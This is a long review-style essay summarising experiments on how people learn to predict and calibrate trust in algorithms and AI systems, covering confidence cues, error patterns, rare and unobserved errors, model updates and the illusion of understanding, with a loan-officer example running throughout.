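Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, did measure change over trials. They had 200 people judge whether an AI had correctly identified the most common colour of dot in a brief animation. The AI gave a confidence score with its answer, and people learned after each of 50 judgments whether they had been correct. The numbers of dots were equal, so watching the animation didn't help. The AI was right half the time, and its confidence score was the only clue to when it was right.

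When high confidence meant that the AI was probably right, people's accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten trials to 86% in the last ten. Groups with an overconfident AI (55% to 87%) or an underconfident one (62% to 88%) did about as well. A fourth group had an AI that was usually wrong when it was confident and usually right when it was unconfident. Their accuracy rose from 42% to only 69%, and 44% of them were still at or below 60% over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% of people in each of the other groups.

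To explain the difference, Li and Steyvers fitted a model of how people turn the displayed confidence c into their own estimate v of the chance that the AI is right:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c)).

Here b is a person's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly she responds to its confidence. If b is 0 and w is 1, she treats that confidence as the AI's chance of being right. Under the model, people began with an estimated average b of 0.60 and w of 0.69, so they read a confidence of 50% as a 65% chance of being right, and 80% as about 83%.

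After each trial, the person compares v with what happened (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and adjusts both numbers. The change in w is

learning rate × (outcome − v) × log(c / (1 − c)).

Suppose someone in the reversed group starts with b at 0.60 and w at 0.59, and the AI is wrong with a confidence of 80%. She had estimated its chance of being right at about 0.80, so the error is −0.80, and the last term is 1.39. The people who eventually learned the reversed pattern had an average learning rate of 0.50 after the AI's mistakes. At that rate, w falls by 0.56 to 0.03, so one confident mistake is almost enough to make her stop treating confidence as a good sign. Those who did not learn it had a rate of 0.015, so the same mistake would lower their w by less than 0.02. The model matched people's judgments on 75% of trials. It describes the difference between learners and non-learners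 well, but does not explain why some people barely reacted to evidence against their first assumption.

People can therefore learn an algorithm's error boundary within minutes if it depends on one visible number and they find out immediately whether the algorithm was right. The players who learned when to distrust Marvin on the assembly line had similar advantages. Li and Steyvers also made the clue unusually strong, since someone who knew the pattern could have judged 97% of cases correctly. A credit algorithm's errors might depend on a combination of income, occupation and local house prices, with no number on the screen to indicate when they were likely.

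### Patterns that people do not find

Feedback does little to help people predict an algorithm if they cannot work out which part of the input matters. In the curve-labelling experiment by Baer and colleagues, each label depended on whether one stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. Similar peaks and valleys elsewhere in the curve did not affect the label. After practice with feedback, people whose heatmaps marked exactly the right stretch correctly predicted 69% of the AI's labels in the test, where guessing would get 50%. Accuracy was 62.5% when the heatmap covered 85% of the right stretch. It was 54.4% with 70% coverage and 52.5% with 55% coverage, so those two groups had learned almost nothing.

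The 69% average combines two very different kinds of result. Of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps, 23 predicted at least 80% of the labels, while many of the others stayed close to chance. This group's average was reliably above chance by the seventh practice trial, but the other three groups' averages never were during practice. The results with poor heatmaps suggest that people may struggle to learn from feedback alone, although those heatmaps may also have misled participants.

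In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) investigated which algorithms people can learn to predict. They randomly assigned 1,250 people to 25 algorithms that rank political posts on social media. Participants first studied a feed ranked by the algorithm. They then practised predicting which of two new posts it would rank higher, with feedback, and finally took a test without feedback.

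People predicted 85% of the rankings correctly on average for the five algorithms that ranked posts by number of likes, date, severe toxicity, how factual they seemed, or quality of writing. For the other 20 algorithms, the average was 54%, barely above guessing. Accuracy was at least 79.6% for each of the five and at most 61.6% for each of the 20.

Popowski and colleagues argue that people can predict an algorithm only if it follows a concept that comes readily to mind, the concept is a single coherent idea, and the algorithm applies it much as they would themselves. Technical simplicity does not matter. The toxicity ranking relied on a complex deep-learning system, but people already have an idea of what a nasty post looks like. Ranking posts by their share of commas only requires counting, but hardly anyone would think of it. People tended to fall back on familiar ideas instead. When the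 algorithm ignored likes, views and reposts, 44% of participants still believed that it used them.

The 85% probably overstates how much people learned from practice. Someone who assumes that feeds favour popular posts could predict the likes algorithm without any practice, and the researchers didn't test people beforehand to check for this. They also made the comparisons fairly easy by choosing posts from near the top and bottom of the ranking. The average for the other algorithms was low partly because the researchers had added random noise to some of them, which nobody could have predicted.

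Some people also did well for the wrong reasons. One participant scored 87% by putting the shorter post first, although her algorithm used a formula based on likes, reposts and views. Her method worked because shorter posts happened to rank higher among those she saw, and it might have failed on a different set.

If this theory is right, officers would find it hard to learn a credit score with forty inputs unless they already had a single idea, such as "financially stretched", that sorted applicants in roughly the same way as the score does. But the experiment took about 20 minutes, and people might find less obvious patterns over a year.

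### Deciding which translations to trust

Predictions in a test affect only a small bonus. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied something closer to ordinary use. For each of 16 short passages, their 45 participants heard the spoken French, saw a machine translation of each sentence into English, and decided which sentences to send to a "professional" for retranslation. A separate AI system then used the resulting text to answer a multiple-choice question, so participants needed to find only the mistakes that would lead that system to the wrong answer.

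A correct answer was worth 12 points, minus a share for each sentence sent. If a participant missed a mistake that led to a wrong answer, she lost six points. Suppose a passage has four sentences and one of them contains such a mistake. The most she can earn is nine points, by sending only that sentence. Her "simple regret" is the difference between this maximum and what she actually earns:

| Sentences she sends | Points | Simple regret |
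|---|---|---|
| Only the faulty one | 9 | 0 |
| The faulty one and one other | 6 | 3 |
| All four | 0 | 9 |
| None, or only sound ones | −6 | 15 |

The rule favours caution. Suppose she suspects one sentence, trusts the other three, and puts the chance of a serious mistake at p. Sending the sentence earns nine points either way. Leaving it alone earns 12(1 − p) − 6p, or 12 − 18p, on average, so sending it is better whenever p is above one in six.

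Across all participants, points and correct answers rose over the 16 passages and regret fell. The improvement came from people with intermediate or fluent French. Those with intermediate French improved fastest, perhaps because the fluent ones did well from the start. Regret rose among people with only basic French. They sent more and more sentences to avoid the penalty, which suggests they had not learned to tell which ones were faulty.

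People relied mostly on the surface of the text. They improved most at catching incomplete or unnatural-sounding translations and mistakes caused by noise or similar-sounding words. In their notes, they mentioned unnaturally literal translation most often. They had the most trouble with the system's tendency to do worse on sport than on science. No single sentence shows this tendency, so to discover it a person has to remember which passages went wrong and notice their topics.

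Han and colleagues also gave some people a transcript of the French as the system had heard it, and others a translation with likely errors highlighted. The average final score was 49.80 points with transcripts, 46.87 with no extra help and 38.53 with highlights. Transcripts seemed to help people with intermediate French (56.67 points, against 30.00 without help), but fluent speakers scored lower with them (54.20 against 71.00), possibly because they listened less carefully. Highlights led to the most correct answers, 70% compared with 64.58% without help. But people often requested a retranslation of whatever was highlighted, which they could do without learning where the system failed, and these requests lowered their scores by more than the extra correct answers raised them.

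Each combination of language level and type of help had only four to seven people, so one unusually good or bad participant could change an average considerably. The researchers tested differences in final scores for statistical significance, but not the rates of improvement. No group played without feedback, and some of the improvement may have come from learning the game. For instance, 11 of the 16 passages contained a mistake that led to a wrong answer, so a participant could gain points just by realising that it was usually wise to send something. The instructions also encouraged people to write down the kinds of errors they noticed, which few users of a translation app would do.

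High scores may also reflect knowledge of French rather than of the system, just as a good judge of borrowers can catch a credit algorithm's errors without understanding the algorithm. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment in which novices diagnosed cancer with AI help, raises the same issue. On a scale from 0 to 1, the novices' average divergence from the AI's answer was about 0.76 when the AI was wrong and 0.14 when it was right. The paper treats this difference as evidence that they were developing a mental model of diagnosis, but it is weaker evidence that they could predict the AI's errors.

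### Practice with and without feedback

In these experiments, "feedback" has meant either seeing the algorithm's output, which every user does, or learning whether that output was right (outcome feedback), which many users do late or never. The feedback that Chandrasekaran and colleagues gave workers on Vicki's exact answers consisted only of those answers. Workers without feedback never saw an answer, so they were unlike users who see every output but do not learn whether it is right.

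The gains in exact-answer prediction are therefore a hopeful sign for ordinary use, but the workers had to guess before they saw each answer, which made them notice when they were wrong. A loan officer sees the applicant's form and the score together and doesn't need to guess. None of these experiments compared people who guessed first with people who only read the output.

The closest comparison for failure prediction is a study of reliance on advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave 420 students advice from an AI on five reasoning questions. For each student, the advice on the first four questions was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, the AI argued against a correct answer that the student had given with high confidence. In half of the conditions, students were shown the correct answer after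 each question.

Some students saw only a one-line recommendation, much like the output of a decision algorithm. With feedback, 25% of them accepted the wrong advice on the fifth question if the earlier advice had been right, and 6% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%, which did not differ significantly. Among students who discussed each question with the AI, the gap with feedback was larger: 67% accepted the wrong advice if the earlier advice had been right, and 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, again with no significant difference.

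Reliance is an imperfect measure of what people know. In an earlier experiment without feedback, Jones and colleagues found that students relied equally on good and bad advisers but rated the one that was always right as making fewer errors. The students may have noticed a difference in accuracy that did not affect their decisions. But their ratings did not differ between an adviser that was wrong half the time and one that was wrong every time, and their reliance did not change systematically over the trials.

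## What do users fail to learn from experience, and why?

People can get a fair idea of how accurate an algorithm is overall and still not know what it is good and bad at. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues observed this with a trivia quiz in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023). In the study, 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 questions, each on history of art, video games, cities or maths. After each set, they estimated how many answers they and a partner had got right. Half of the workers had an AI partner and the rest had a human one. Two-thirds of the workers then saw both true scores, while the others never did.

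On average, the workers who saw no scores thought an AI had scored 3.0 points more than they had, and that another person had scored 0.8 points more. These guesses show what people expect in advance.

Workers who saw the scores adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Kelly and colleagues had chosen AI and human partners of almost equal accuracy, so workers saw similar scores with either kind. After 16 sets, workers still rated a good AI about 0.6 points above an equally good person, and a weak AI about 0.2 points above an equally weak person. Without feedback the difference had been 2.2 points, so seeing the scores removed most of it. But workers with a weak partner still predicted about the same score for the partner as for themselves, although the partner scored about three points below the average worker.

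### Strengths and weaknesses

Workers learned much less about the AI's accuracy on individual topics. The weak AI answered 62.5% of the maths questions correctly but only 29.2% of the art questions. After the first round, workers lowered their estimates for all four topics, even though those for maths and video games were already too low. By the last round, their estimates differed by topic, but they were too close together and stayed near the AI's overall average.

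Kelly and colleagues analysed these beliefs with a model from educational testing, in which a score depends on ability minus difficulty. Suppose a worker thinks the AI has an ability of 0.5 and that a set has a difficulty of −0.5 for it. The difference is 1, and the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−difference)) gives 0.73, or about nine correct answers out of 12. If she thinks the difficulty is 1.5, the difference is −1 and she expects about three. Testing experts normally fit such a model to real scores. Kelly and colleagues also fitted it to the workers' estimates, so those results describe how able the workers believed the AI to be.

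The model matched the estimates better when it allowed a separate ability for each topic, so workers had some notion of the AI's strengths. But these perceived abilities were highly correlated, so a worker who thought the AI was good at art usually thought it was good at maths too. The correlations were higher for AI partners than for human ones, although the true abilities of both were about equally correlated. Workers seem to have credited the AI with something like a single general intelligence, so a bad score in art also lowered what they expected in maths. A loan officer who thought this way might start to distrust an algorithm's scores for salaried applicants after seeing it misjudge several farmers.

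The experiment gave people less to learn from than ordinary use would. Workers saw only four scores per topic, each the AI's total for one set, and never saw its answers. Their high expectations were also from January 2023, and people who have used newer AI systems may start with different expectations.

### Errors without a simple pattern

Some errors are harder to learn than others. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that few researchers have compared different patterns of AI errors. Bansal and colleagues did so with Marvin, the AI on the assembly line. Players gained 4 cents for accepting a correct label and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could also press a "compute" button, which supplied the right label but earned nothing. Accepting a label therefore paid on average only if Marvin was right more than 80% of the time, so players had to learn which objects it got wrong.

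In the simpler versions of the game, Marvin failed on one kind of object, such as red squares. In others it failed on two kinds, such as red squares and small circles, and players earned less. They also generally earned less when the objects had more visible properties, which give each mistake more possible explanations. If objects have three properties with two possible values each, a player has to consider 12 combinations such as "red and square", compared with 60 if they have six.

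The player who eventually worked out that Marvin failed on small circles first learned to distrust it only on small red ones, so she went on accepting its labels for small blue ones and lost money. She then learned separately to distrust it on the blue ones, but made another mistake on a red one before she realised that colour was irrelevant.

Errors that took longer to describe were not always harder to deal with. When Marvin failed on only one kind of object, players earned more if that kind was narrower, for example small red circles instead of all small circles. Bansal and colleagues attribute the higher earnings to the errors being more specific.

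They also made the errors less regular. In two versions, Marvin failed on 85% or 70% of the objects that fitted the pattern, and never on the others. This made learning harder, but the share of players who made the best choice still rose over time. In another version, where Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and 15% of those that did not, that share stayed close to 50%.

The payoffs may explain part of that result. Outside the pattern, Marvin was right 85% of the time, so accepting its label earned 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents when it was always right there. Some players may have found the pattern but decided that one cent was not worth the risk. However, the game may overstate how well people learn in general. Each version had 25 players, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who were not trying,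 which probably also removed some who had tried and failed.

A credit algorithm's errors can look random to a loan officer even if they have a definite cause. One reason Bansal and colleagues give is that people and AI systems often have different information. Suppose the algorithm overestimates the risk of people who have recently changed banks, and the change appears in its data but not on the officer's form. Two applicants may then look the same to her when one has a correct score and the other a wrong one. She can't work out from the form which score to distrust, however many such pairs she sees.

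People may also invent a pattern when they cannot find the real one. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) gave an optional AI helper to people with 50 to 100 hours' experience of the strategy game StarCraft II. The researchers made the helper fail in about a third of the rounds, under unusual conditions such as an enemy in the bottom left of the map while the player had an odd number of soldiers. They found no evidence that players' mental models or results improved significantly before the players received explanations. Some players gave the helper human motives, such as fear of big enemies. Others decided after a few failures that it was terrible and were reluctant to use it.

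### Rare errors

Even a simple pattern is hard to discover if it rarely occurs. If a kind of failure affects a share r of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance that a user never encounters it in n cases is (1 − r)^n. For a failure that affects 1% of cases, the chance of never encountering it in 100 cases is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| How often the failure occurs | Never met in 100 cases | Never met in 500 cases | Never met in 2,000 cases |
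|---|---|---|---|
| 1 case in 100 | 37% | 0.7% | almost 0% |
| 1 case in 1,000 | 90% | 61% | 14% |
| 1 case in 10,000 | 99% | 95% | 82% |

A loan officer who sees two thousand scores in a year will almost certainly encounter the most common of these failures but probably never the rarest, which may still be the most expensive if it involves a large loan.

Users can't recognise a pattern from one failure. If a type of failure affects 1% of cases, about 37% of users would never see it in 100 cases and another 37% would see it exactly once, so about three-quarters would see it at most once. An officer who has seen the algorithm misjudge one beekeeper can't tell whether it is bad at judging beekeepers or made an isolated mistake.

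The user must also find out that the output was wrong. If the officer learns the outcome in only one case out of five, the chance that she discovers no failure of this kind in 100 cases rises from 37% to 82%. Checking more cases would help, but a reliable algorithm gives her little reason to do so. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) points out that people who have always found an assistant right can sensibly copy its answers, while people who have seen an automated aid make mistakes check its advice more. Users may therefore be less likely to notice a failure when the algorithm rarely fails.

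People tend to give rare events too little weight, even after experiencing them. According to *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), this is one of the most robust findings about people who learn the odds from experience. People who read a description of the odds tend to give rare events too much weight. An officer who read in a manual that the algorithm fails on 1% of applicants might therefore be more careful than a colleague who had seen those failures. People also become less sensitive to a rare event for about three trials after it happens, then more sensitive for a while, peaking 12 to 15 trials after the event.

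There is some evidence of a similar difference with AI agents, which carry out tasks for users. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) analyses 365 ratings of possible failures, including 187 of failures the person had experienced. People rated these failures as less severe than ones they considered plausible but had not experienced, and they were more willing to delegate in future. Experience may have reassured them, but people who worry less about failures may also delegate more and so experience more of them. The ratings of experienced failures also leave out any that people didn't notice, which could include some of the most harmful.

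### Missing outcomes

More experience does not help users learn about errors they never see. Lenders do not find out whether the people they refused would have repaid, which can leave a loan officer with no idea how good an algorithm is.

Suppose a lending algorithm assesses 1,000 applicants, flags 200 as high risk and approves the other 800. A loan officer follows it every time, and 760 of the 800 borrowers repay. She sees that the algorithm was right about 95% of the people who got loans. If all 200 refused applicants would have defaulted, it was right about 960 of the 1,000, or 96%. If all 200 would have repaid, it was right about only 760, or 76%. Her experience would be the same in both cases. If she followed the algorithm for another ten years, she could estimate its accuracy for approved applicants more precisely, but she still wouldn't know how many refused applicants would have repaid.

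She might choose to override a few flags, but she would learn little from those cases about the other flagged applicants. The bank would learn more by lending to a random sample of flagged applicants, though it would lose money on those who defaulted.

In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023), de Véricourt and Gurkan study this problem with a mathematical model of someone who supervises a machine in high-stakes decisions, such as a doctor deciding whether to perform a biopsy. In the model, the doctor finds out whether the machine was right only if she performs the biopsy. She wants to make the best choice for each patient, so she does not order biopsies just to test the machine.

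They show that she may never make up her mind about the machine. Under some conditions, she keeps overruling it regularly without ever dismissing it. She may also come to believe, wrongly, that it makes better recommendations than she does. Seeing more cases doesn't necessarily correct her, because her decisions determine which recommendations she can check. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, an article from the business school where both researchers teach, adds that someone who keeps overruling a machine is not necessarily averse to algorithms and may simply have had no chance to learn how good the machine is.

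These results come from a model, not from observing doctors. They also depend on how little the doctor can learn when she doesn't do a biopsy. In practice, a patient whose tumour she missed may return with symptoms, and she would then learn that she should have done one. A lender rarely gets such late evidence about an applicant it refused.

### First impressions

People who see the same outputs in a different order can reach different conclusions. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed 111 people 40 pictures of insects and similar animals. Each picture came with a name from a simulated AI and a heatmap of the areas the name was supposedly based on. Participants had to judge for themselves whether each name was right. The AI was right about 19 pictures and wrong about 21. Some participants saw all the correct names first, and others saw all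 the wrong ones first. About half had studied insects at university for at least a year, and the others knew little or nothing about them.

Among people who knew about insects, those who saw the correct names first gave higher estimates of the AI's overall accuracy at the end than those who saw the mistakes first. The people who saw the correct names first started with high trust and lowered it as the mistakes appeared. Those who saw the mistakes first started with low trust and raised it only slightly, although every later name was correct. Only eight of these 27 people said their trust had increased, and five said it had decreased. One noticed that the AI had improved but wrote that its earlier mistakes were "too scandalous". Everyone had seen the same 40 answers, so the early ones must have influenced the accuracy estimates more than the late ones.

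The novices overestimated the AI's accuracy whichever order they saw. They probably failed to recognise many of the mistakes, so it made little difference when the mistakes came. A user who gets no outcome feedback can learn about errors only if she knows enough to spot them. The effect of order is probably weaker in ordinary use, because real algorithms rarely make all their mistakes in one block and few that people use at work are wrong more than half the time.

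A bad first impression of an AI can lead people to make fewer errors when using it. In *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2022), participants used an AI that recognised actions in cooking videos to check whether people had followed kitchen rules. The researchers ordered the rules so that participants saw either the AI's strengths or its weaknesses first. People who saw its strengths first formed a more accurate picture of what it could do, but they relied on it too much and made more errors. People who saw its weaknesses first underestimated it, relied more on themselves and made fewer errors. However, someone who is cautious enough to stop consulting an AI no longer gets the evidence that might change her mind about it.

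### Changing views of an unchanging algorithm

People's estimates of an algorithm's accuracy can also change when its accuracy does not. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments with systems that were right 80% of the time in each of three rounds. Participants judged whether each output was right and estimated the system's accuracy after each round.

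In the first experiment, 107 people looked at 30 pictures per round in which the system had tried to mark human faces. Their estimates of its accuracy fell between the first round and the third. The other two experiments used 15 textbook passages per round. A different system labelled each passage as history or computer science and listed the five words that had contributed most to its decision. Estimates of its accuracy rose among both the 144 online workers and the 94 students. The order of the passages varied in the student experiment, so the rise did not depend on one order.

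These results do not show whether people's estimates became more or less accurate, because Honeycutt and colleagues tested the estimates from different rounds against each other, not against the true figure of 80%. A five-point drop would improve an estimate of 90% but worsen an estimate of 80%. People may have started too high with the pictures and too low with the passages, in which case both changes were improvements.

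Honeycutt and colleagues instead think that the kind of task influenced people's opinions. A box around something that is not a face is an obvious mistake. According to earlier work cited in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), errors on tasks that seem easy lower people's estimates more. People working with the passages may gradually have come to accept the system's reasons. The tasks differed in too many ways to confirm this explanation.

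Two other explanations are less likely. The researchers told some participants that the system was learning from their corrections, which might have led them to expect an improvement, but estimates of the text system also rose among people who were not told this. Participants did not simply overlook the errors either, because the analysis included only people who had correctly judged at least 75% of the system's right answers and at least 75% of its wrong ones.

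### Updates

When a developer changes an algorithm, what users have learned about it can become false. In their paper on backward compatibility, Bansal and colleagues had people play the Marvin game for 150 rounds and raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% after round 75. For some players, the update removed old errors without adding new ones. If Marvin had failed on all blue squares, for example, it now failed only on small blue squares. For other players, Marvin began to fail on objects it had got right before.

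Players earned more after the update that added no new errors, but after the update that added some, they earned less than players whose AI had stayed at 80% throughout. Their earnings eventually stabilised, but they first had to discover that Marvin had changed and then learn its new errors.

Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right.

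A score of 1 means that the new version makes no new errors. Suppose a credit algorithm improves from 800 correct labels per 1,000 applicants to 850, with a compatibility of 0.9. It still labels 720 of the original 800 applicants correctly, and it now also correctly labels 130 of the 200 it used to get wrong. An officer who knew the old error boundary perfectly, but has not heard about the update, still trusts the algorithm on the same 800 applicants, although it now mislabels 80 of them. She also still checks the other 200, and 130 of those checks are no longer necessary.

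At Marvin's rates, she would have earned $32 before the update (800 × 4 cents) and $16 after it (720 × 4 cents minus 80 × 16 cents). Her earnings halve even though the algorithm has become more accurate. An officer who had learned nothing about the old version and checked every case would not have lost any money.

Ordinary training methods do not prevent this. Bansal and colleagues trained models on 200 examples and then retrained them on 5,000. With one common type of model, the compatibility score was 0.72 for predicting reoffending, 0.66 for credit risk and 0.40 for deaths in hospital. So of every 100 borrowers the old credit model had judged correctly, the new one misjudged 34, even though it was better overall. Updating a well-trained model would probably cause less disruption. The researchers also found that developers can reduce the problem by penalizing new errors during training.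 This often made an update somewhat more compatible with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy more.

Better algorithms can lead to worse results even if they make no new kinds of errors. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) analyses a mathematical model of workers who decide how much effort to put into each project they do with an AI. If workers judge the AI's ability correctly, a more capable AI improves their joint results. If they overrate it, they may cut their effort so much that a more capable AI makes the results worse. Workers who underrate the AI still benefit when it improves, but more slowly.

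## Does use make people feel they understand more than they do?

People may not realise that they have failed to learn where an algorithm goes wrong. After a year of using a credit score, a loan officer knows the screen, the cut-off and the usual range of scores, and she could easily mistake this for knowledge of the algorithm.

### Ratings before and after fifteen cases

Zanwar (2023), in *Influence of the algorithm's reliability and transparency in the user's decision-making process*, asked directly how using an algorithm changes people's understanding of it. In this online study, 61 people, 45 of them medical students or professionals, estimated the probability that each of 15 skin lesions was melanoma, a skin cancer, with the help of an algorithm's estimates. Before the first lesion and after the last, they rated three statements about their understanding of the algorithm from 1 to 7.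 The average rating rose from 4.58 to 4.88. Zanwar does not mention telling participants which lesions were melanoma, so they apparently had to rely on their own knowledge to judge whether the algorithm was right.

The 0.3-point rise is small compared with the differences between people, whose ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.3 points both times. Zanwar concludes only that the difference was not large, and reports no statistical test of it. In a group of 61, the rise would be statistically significant only if the correlation between people's first and second ratings was above about 0.6.

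Even if the rise in ratings was real, using the algorithm may not have caused it, because no comparison group rated its understanding twice without judging lesions in between. The study also did not test actual understanding. If participants had learned something true about the algorithm, they were right to raise their ratings.

About half of the participants used an algorithm that was right about all 15 lesions, while the others used one that was noticeably wrong about three. People's estimates differed from the reliable algorithm's by 14 percentage points on average and from the unreliable one's by 20, so they probably rejected at least some of the wrong answers. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in their confidence in the algorithm's answers or in how they evaluated it at the end. The study had so few participants that it could have missed a modest difference, but people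 may also disagree with an algorithm about particular cases without changing their general opinion of it.

Participants already rated their understanding above the middle of the scale after seeing only a demonstration case, and about half of them had received no information about the algorithm. If they overestimated their understanding at the end, most of the overestimate may have been there from the start. Professionals can be more modest about their understanding. In a survey of 1,271 dermatologists by Polesie and colleagues, cited by Zanwar, over 85% agreed that algorithms were increasingly common in their field, but only about 23% said they understood how the algorithms worked.

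### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also overestimate how well they understand zippers and can openers. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil demonstrated this in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items. They wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of the items worked, answered a question that required knowledge of the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. They also rated their understanding again.

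People rated their understanding lower after writing their explanations than before. Other researchers later calculated from two of the experiments that the drop was about half a standard deviation (0.49). People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. By analogy, a loan officer may be right that she knows the procedures for entering an application and overriding a flag, but wrong that she knows how the algorithm calculates a score.

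Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, summarise four proposed causes of the illusion, all of which could affect someone who uses an algorithm at work:

- People overestimate how well they remember what they have observed. An officer may feel that she knows which applicants got high scores until she has to describe them.
- People who can name the parts of a system often assume they know how the parts work together. The officer can name every box on the application form.
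- It is hard to imagine what a complete explanation of a complex system would contain, so people can't tell how much is missing from theirs. With a simple fact, such as the capital of Peru, they know at once whether they have the answer.
- Most people have little practice in explaining complex things.

*Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests another cause. People may confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Everyday language encourages this confusion, since someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to connect a phone to it, not to hear about radio waves. Use seems especially likely to strengthen the confusion. After a year, the officer is very good at operating the system, so if a researcher asks how well she understands it, she may honestly answer "very well" and mean only that she knows how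 to operate it.

*Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) describes a similar mistake. People who have used an AI assistant for weeks may assume they know how it thinks and skip its explanations, although their intuitions may come from superficial patterns. The example is hypothetical, and the paper offers no data on how often this happens.

Professional users may be more prone than other people to overestimate their understanding. Gaviria and Corredor cite research in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday things such as WiFi. One possible reason is that people claim knowledge they think they should have, and a loan officer presumably thinks she should understand the scores she uses. The evidence is mixed. Gaviria and Corredor found such an effect in earlier work, but in a later experiment 255 students rated their understanding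 of events in their country's history, and the social desirability of the knowledge had no direct effect on how much they overestimated it. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests instead that people may feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. A loan officer might similarly feel she knows what is in the system's manual because she keeps a copy in her desk.

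### Algorithms and human experts

People may be less prone to this illusion about algorithms than about human experts. Bonezzi and colleagues compared the two in a series of experiments, which Young (2022) summarises for the British Psychological Society in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*. In the first experiment, online participants read about either a human expert or an algorithm deciding whether a defendant would reoffend, whether an MRI scan showed a disease, or whom to hire based on a video interview. In all three cases, participants said they understood the decision process better when the decision-maker was human.

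Another group had to explain the process before rating how well they understood it. Their ratings were lower for both humans and algorithms, but the effect was larger for humans, and in some cases the difference between the two disappeared. People therefore seem to overestimate their understanding of algorithms somewhat, but less than their understanding of experts.

Bonezzi and colleagues think this is because people assume that other humans make decisions much as they do. When participants read that non-experts could easily judge a defendant's risk of reoffending, they claimed to understand the human expert better, but not the algorithm. When they thought about how they differed from a radiologist, they rated their understanding of the radiologist lower, but thinking about how they differed from an algorithm had no such effect.

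Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, report similar results from five experiments with 2,699 participants. People overestimated how well they understood doctors' decision-making and believed they understood doctors better than algorithms, which made them more reluctant to use the algorithms. Brief interventions that increased people's perceived understanding of an algorithm also made them more willing to use it. Such interventions also worked outside the laboratory, in a sixth study that used online advertisements for an app that detects skin cancer.

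Participants in Bonezzi and colleagues' experiments only read about the algorithms, so their ratings show what people believe before they use one. With use, an officer who agrees with most of the flags might start to assume that the algorithm judges applicants the way she does, and then overestimate her understanding of it, as people do with human experts. Some of the StarCraft players described earlier did attribute human motives to their AI helper, but nobody measured whether this made them feel they understood it.

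### From first outputs to test results

Chromik and colleagues tracked how people rated their understanding of an algorithm, from their first look at its outputs until they saw their results on a test. Participants played private lenders on an online platform, where each loan request came with a predicted risk of default. The predictions came from a working model that used seven inputs and combined the votes of 100 decision trees. It was correct for 83% of the loans the researchers checked it on.

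The researchers explained three points on the seven-point rating scale. A 1 meant people thought they could name the inputs and say what the model predicted. A 4 meant they thought they understood the relative importance of the inputs. A 7 meant they thought they also understood the effects of particular values and how inputs might interact.

The 107 online participants went through five stages and rated their understanding after each one:

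1. They looked for about five minutes at a table of 16 loan requests and their predicted risks, and tried to work out how the AI made its predictions.
2. They had up to ten minutes with a version that coloured inputs red if they had raised the predicted risk and blue if they had lowered it. They could also load other requests or invent one.
3. They wrote 50 to 100 words about how the model behaved.
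4. They took a test of eight questions.
5. They saw how many of their answers matched the AI's, along with the correct predictions and their explanations.

Another 40 people did the study in video calls with a researcher, but without the first stage. Their average ratings were:

| Rating given after | Online | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing outputs only | 4.33 | no such stage |
| Exploring explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
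| Writing an explanation | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Taking the test | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Seeing the results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

In six of the eight test questions, people predicted a new request's risk by choosing one of five ranges, such as 0–20%. In the other two, they picked the request with the highest or lowest risk from a set of three. Guessing would give 1.86 correct answers on average. Online participants averaged 2.66 and supervised participants 2.85, about what they would have scored by knowing one answer and guessing the rest.

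The first rating is the most relevant to use without explanations, because people had seen only inputs and outputs. After about five minutes, they already rated their understanding slightly above the scale point for knowing the relative importance of the inputs. However, seeing the outputs may not have made them feel this way, since nobody gave a rating beforehand. Zanwar's participants gave a similar rating before using their algorithm, although on a different scale. Studying a table is also not quite the same as using an algorithm to make decisions.

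Explanations then raised the online average by 0.42 points. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model had a similar effect, raising people's ratings of their understanding from 3.61 to 3.96.

Taking the test did not lower people's ratings. The online average barely changed, and the supervised average rose slightly. People predicted the model's output several times without noticing how little they knew, presumably because they could not tell their wrong answers from their right ones. After seeing the results, however, 67% of the online participants and 45% of the supervised ones lowered their rating by at least one point.

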